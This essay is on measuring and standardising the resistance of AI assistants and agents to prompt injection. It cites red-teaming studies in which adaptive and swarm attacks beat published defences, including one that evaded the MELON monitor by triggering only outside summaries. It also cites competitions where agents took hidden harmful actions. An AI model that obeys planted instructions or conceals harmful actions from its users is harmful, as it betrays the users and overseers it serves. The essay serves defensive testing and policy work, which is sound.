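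Real attempts are often not independent either. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If the attempts were independent, the last two figures would be about 38% and 99%. Some situations are probably much harder to attack than others, so repeating an attack helps less than the formula predicts. For the same reason, a tester learns less from 300 failed attempts in one situation than from one failed attempt in each of 300 situations.

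### Attackers who know the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using adaptive attacks, which are tailored to each defence. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates close to zero. The automated attacks generated text, tried it on the defended model, scored the result and used the score to improve the text. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants.

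Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against both marking the retrieved text and repeating the user's request, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against each. The attack success rate against a model trained to resist injection rose from 2% to 96%. Three of four detectors that screened text for attacks let through more than 90% of them, and the best let through 71%.

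Attacks on a defence called MELON succeeded more often when they used knowledge of its design. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with a request for a summary in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same action both times, MELON attributes the action to the retrieved text and flags an attack. An automated search got past MELON 76% of the time without information about how it worked. When given the design, the search found instructions that took effect only when the model was not summarising, and its success rate rose to 95%.

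The search succeeded 69% of the time on a selected set of scenarios, while the human participants broke every one. This compares one program with hundreds of people, but a real product may also face that many. The automated attackers had generous computing budgets and could see the detectors' confidence scores. A criminal might lack these advantages, so the results do not predict how often criminals will succeed. They do show that the developers' near-zero rates measured resistance to old attacks. Nasr and colleagues conclude that failing to break a defence in a test does not prove it robust.

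Defences that limit an assistant from outside the model, such as CaMeL, have faced less of this testing. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers have validated them mainly on fixed attacks, the method that made earlier defences look strong. They tested Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules. It cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. Because the team used one small model and one handwritten attack template, they say the result is consistent with defences outside the model being harder to beat but does not prove it.

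*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes campaigns of 500 rounds in which an automated attacker tried to make chatbots disclose protected information. The strongest defences that relied on the model held for 247 to 277 rounds and then failed, so a tester who stopped after 200 rounds would have passed them. A filter on the chatbot's output let no protected information through in 15,000 attacks.

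### Results on newer models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and its reply gave no sign of it. At least one attack succeeded against every model. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

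The same data look much worse when counted by scenario. Participants found a working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. A supplier could truthfully quote either 0.5% (per attempt) or 35% (per scenario) for Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating the rates per attempt as a measure of security in real use, partly because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger.

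Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the tested attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. Testing a strong model with attacks developed on weak ones can therefore make it look safer than it is. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says security tests have to keep changing because attackers tailor their methods to each target. Gray Swan, which ran the competition, held further rounds up to August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

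Some models have become better at resisting attack. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes attack success rates against Opus 5 of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. The rate within 15 attempts was 5.5% against Opus 4.8 and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In November 2026, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether such progress had solved the problem. For *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, they built 100 scenarios in which the attacker's goal was harmless but unrelated to the user's request. For example, planted text told an agent that was booking a tutoring session to log someone's vital signs. Because the instruction was not dangerous, a model had to ignore it on the grounds that it did not come from the user. Teams of AI agents searched for planted text that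 the model would obey, sharing notes and their best attempts.

Even the most robust models followed planted instructions when they faced the strongest attackers. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, whose developers publish the weights, resisted attacks poorly despite scoring well on standard capability tests. The tests also covered four versions of Gemini with Google's protections outside the model switched off, so a finished product might do better. Every model was easier to attack when the attacker was more capable, so a product can become less secure as attackers get better AI, even if its software does not change.

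### Why proofs are missing

Testing matters partly because developers generally cannot prove that their models resist attack. Vassilev and colleagues say that many machine-learning tasks have no theoretically secure algorithm, which makes designing defences "an inherently ad hoc and fallible process". Engineers in aviation and cryptography can use formal verification, a mathematical check that a system meets its specification, but it is expensive even there, and researchers have not yet extended it to today's large models. Randomised smoothing can guarantee resistance to altered images, but only when the changes are much smaller than a sticker.

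Vassilev and colleagues also cite a result showing that if a language model has any chance of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompts will trigger that behaviour. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it therefore leaves the model open to attack.

Another difficulty is the lack of reliable benchmarks. Researchers use different assumptions and methods, so their results are often impossible to compare. Making a system more robust can also make it less accurate. Suppose one sign recogniser reads 99% of clean signs and 40% of altered ones correctly, and a second reads 96% and 70%. Neither is better at both, so the carmaker has to decide which kind of sign matters more. It can rule out a third that reads 95% and 60%, because the second is better at both. Vassilev and colleagues recommend measuring such properties together, since a paper that reports only robustness may leave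 out a large loss of accuracy.

### Detecting an altered image

Rejecting an altered image sounds easier than classifying it correctly. But Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof by Tramèr, a computer scientist, that the two tasks are equivalent. His argument concerns changes of limited size. It starts with a system that accepts and correctly classifies a clean image. If an attacker changes the image by up to ε, the system either still gives the right answer or rejects the image. From this system, one can build a classifier that never rejects and is correct for changes of up to ε/2:

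1. Take an altered image that is at most ε/2 from the clean original.
2. Search all the images within ε/2 of the altered one for an image that the system accepts. There must be at least one, because the original is among them.
3. Return the class of the accepted image. It is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the system must have classified it correctly.

The search could take impossibly long, so this is not a practical way to build a classifier. The word "equivalent" also leaves out that the protected distance is halved. But the proof is useful for checking ambitious claims. If a company says it can detect all images altered by up to a certain amount, it is also claiming that a classifier exists that is robust to alterations half that size, which may be far beyond anything researchers have achieved.

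The proof assumes that one can measure the distance between two inputs and that the attacker stays within a limit. There is no obvious way to measure the distance between sentences, since adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning while barely changing its text. The proof therefore does not apply directly to filters for planted instructions.

### How much risk is acceptable

Even an exact success rate would not be enough for a company to decide whether to release its product. Suppose an assistant reads a million documents a day, one in 10,000 contains a planted instruction, and 1% of those instructions work. That makes one successful attack a day. A company might accept that if the attack biases a product summary, but not if it unlocks a car.

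NIST does not set an acceptable level of risk, ETSI leaves that decision to operators, and R155 leaves it to approval authorities. For chatbots, the company that profits from releasing the product therefore often decides how much risk its customers bear. A regulator could at least require the company to set its risk limit before testing, so that it cannot choose a limit to fit the results.

### Scoring a weakness that has no patch

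Security teams usually track software flaws with two linked systems. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is the public register that lists EchoLeak. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is a scale for rating severity, and Microsoft and the National Vulnerability Database gave EchoLeak different scores on it. EchoLeak suited a CVE record because it was a specific way to get data out of a specific product, and Microsoft could fix it.

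The model's tendency to follow instructions in an email is harder to record. It affects every product that gives the model outside text, and a new version of the model may reduce the attack's success rate without bringing it to zero. The rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% to 2.0% between two Claude models, which reduced the weakness, but nobody could mark it as fixed. Retraining a car's sign recogniser may also stop one sticker pattern from working but not others.

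CVSS includes a rough rating of how complex an attack is, but no success rate. A prompt injection that works 2% of the time could get the same score as one that works 80% of the time. The harm also depends on which tools the assistant can use, so a single score for the model would mean little.

CVE records remain useful for the parts that engineers can repair, such as a chat window that loads images from any address. For the model itself, a record should give the version, the tools, the attacks tried, their success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, and the test date.

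### What a useful test would require

Baseline standards are still useful, even if they cannot show that a product resists a determined attacker. Vassilev and colleagues argue that testing before release can close many routes of attack and make an attack more work than most attackers are willing to do. Nasr and colleagues consider detectors similarly useful because they are easy to install and block some unsophisticated attacks. Much of the planted text on the web follows a few recurring templates, so even a fixed set of tests could expose a chatbot that is vulnerable to them. A baseline can also require the removal of permissions that a product never needed.

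A standard for products that could cause serious harm could add a test against an attacker with specified knowledge and abilities. Narisetty and colleagues describe a suitable attacker for testing agents. This attacker controls at least one source of untrusted text, knows the defences and can keep adjusting the attack, but cannot change the model's weights or the software that enforces the rules. The table uses invented numbers to show what a requirement might contain.

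| Part of the requirement | Shop's chatbot | Self-driving car at a stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| System tested | Model, instructions, tools and safeguards as customers use them | Software, sensors, map and emergency brake as sold |
| Attacker | Posts reviews and knows the defences | Alters or prints signs and owns the same model of car |
| Effort allowed | Ten working days and 10,000 queries | Ten working days and 200 test drives |
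| What counts as failure | A customer's address leaves the shop | The car crosses the junction without stopping |
| Pass mark | No failure in 300 repeats of the strongest attack | No failure in 60 repeats of the strongest attack |
| Normal performance | Share of ordinary questions answered correctly | Share of unaltered signs obeyed |
| When to repeat | New model, new tool or new published attack | New software or new published attack |

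The system has to be tested with its safeguards on because they can change the result considerably. According to VentureBeat, 7.03% of single attack attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment succeeded without its safeguards, and 2.09% succeeded with them. The requirement also has to cover normal performance, or a company could pass with a chatbot that refuses every question.

The testers should use the allowed effort to find the strongest attack, then repeat it in fresh situations, as CAISI did with the tasks it held back. If the attack fails 300 times in a row, the 1% bound applies to the best attack skilled people could find in ten days. That is much more informative than a bound for a list of old attacks. For the car, 60 failures in a row give a bound of about 5%, which may be too high for a busy junction, but each further drive takes time and money.

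ETSI recommends independent testers but does not require them. Independence matters more when testers attack the system than when they check documents, because a developer has little reason to spend ten days trying to break a product it is about to sell. The cost of the full test would be hard to justify for a chatbot that only answers questions about opening hours, so a regulator could require the test only for systems where one successful attack could empty a bank account or injure someone.
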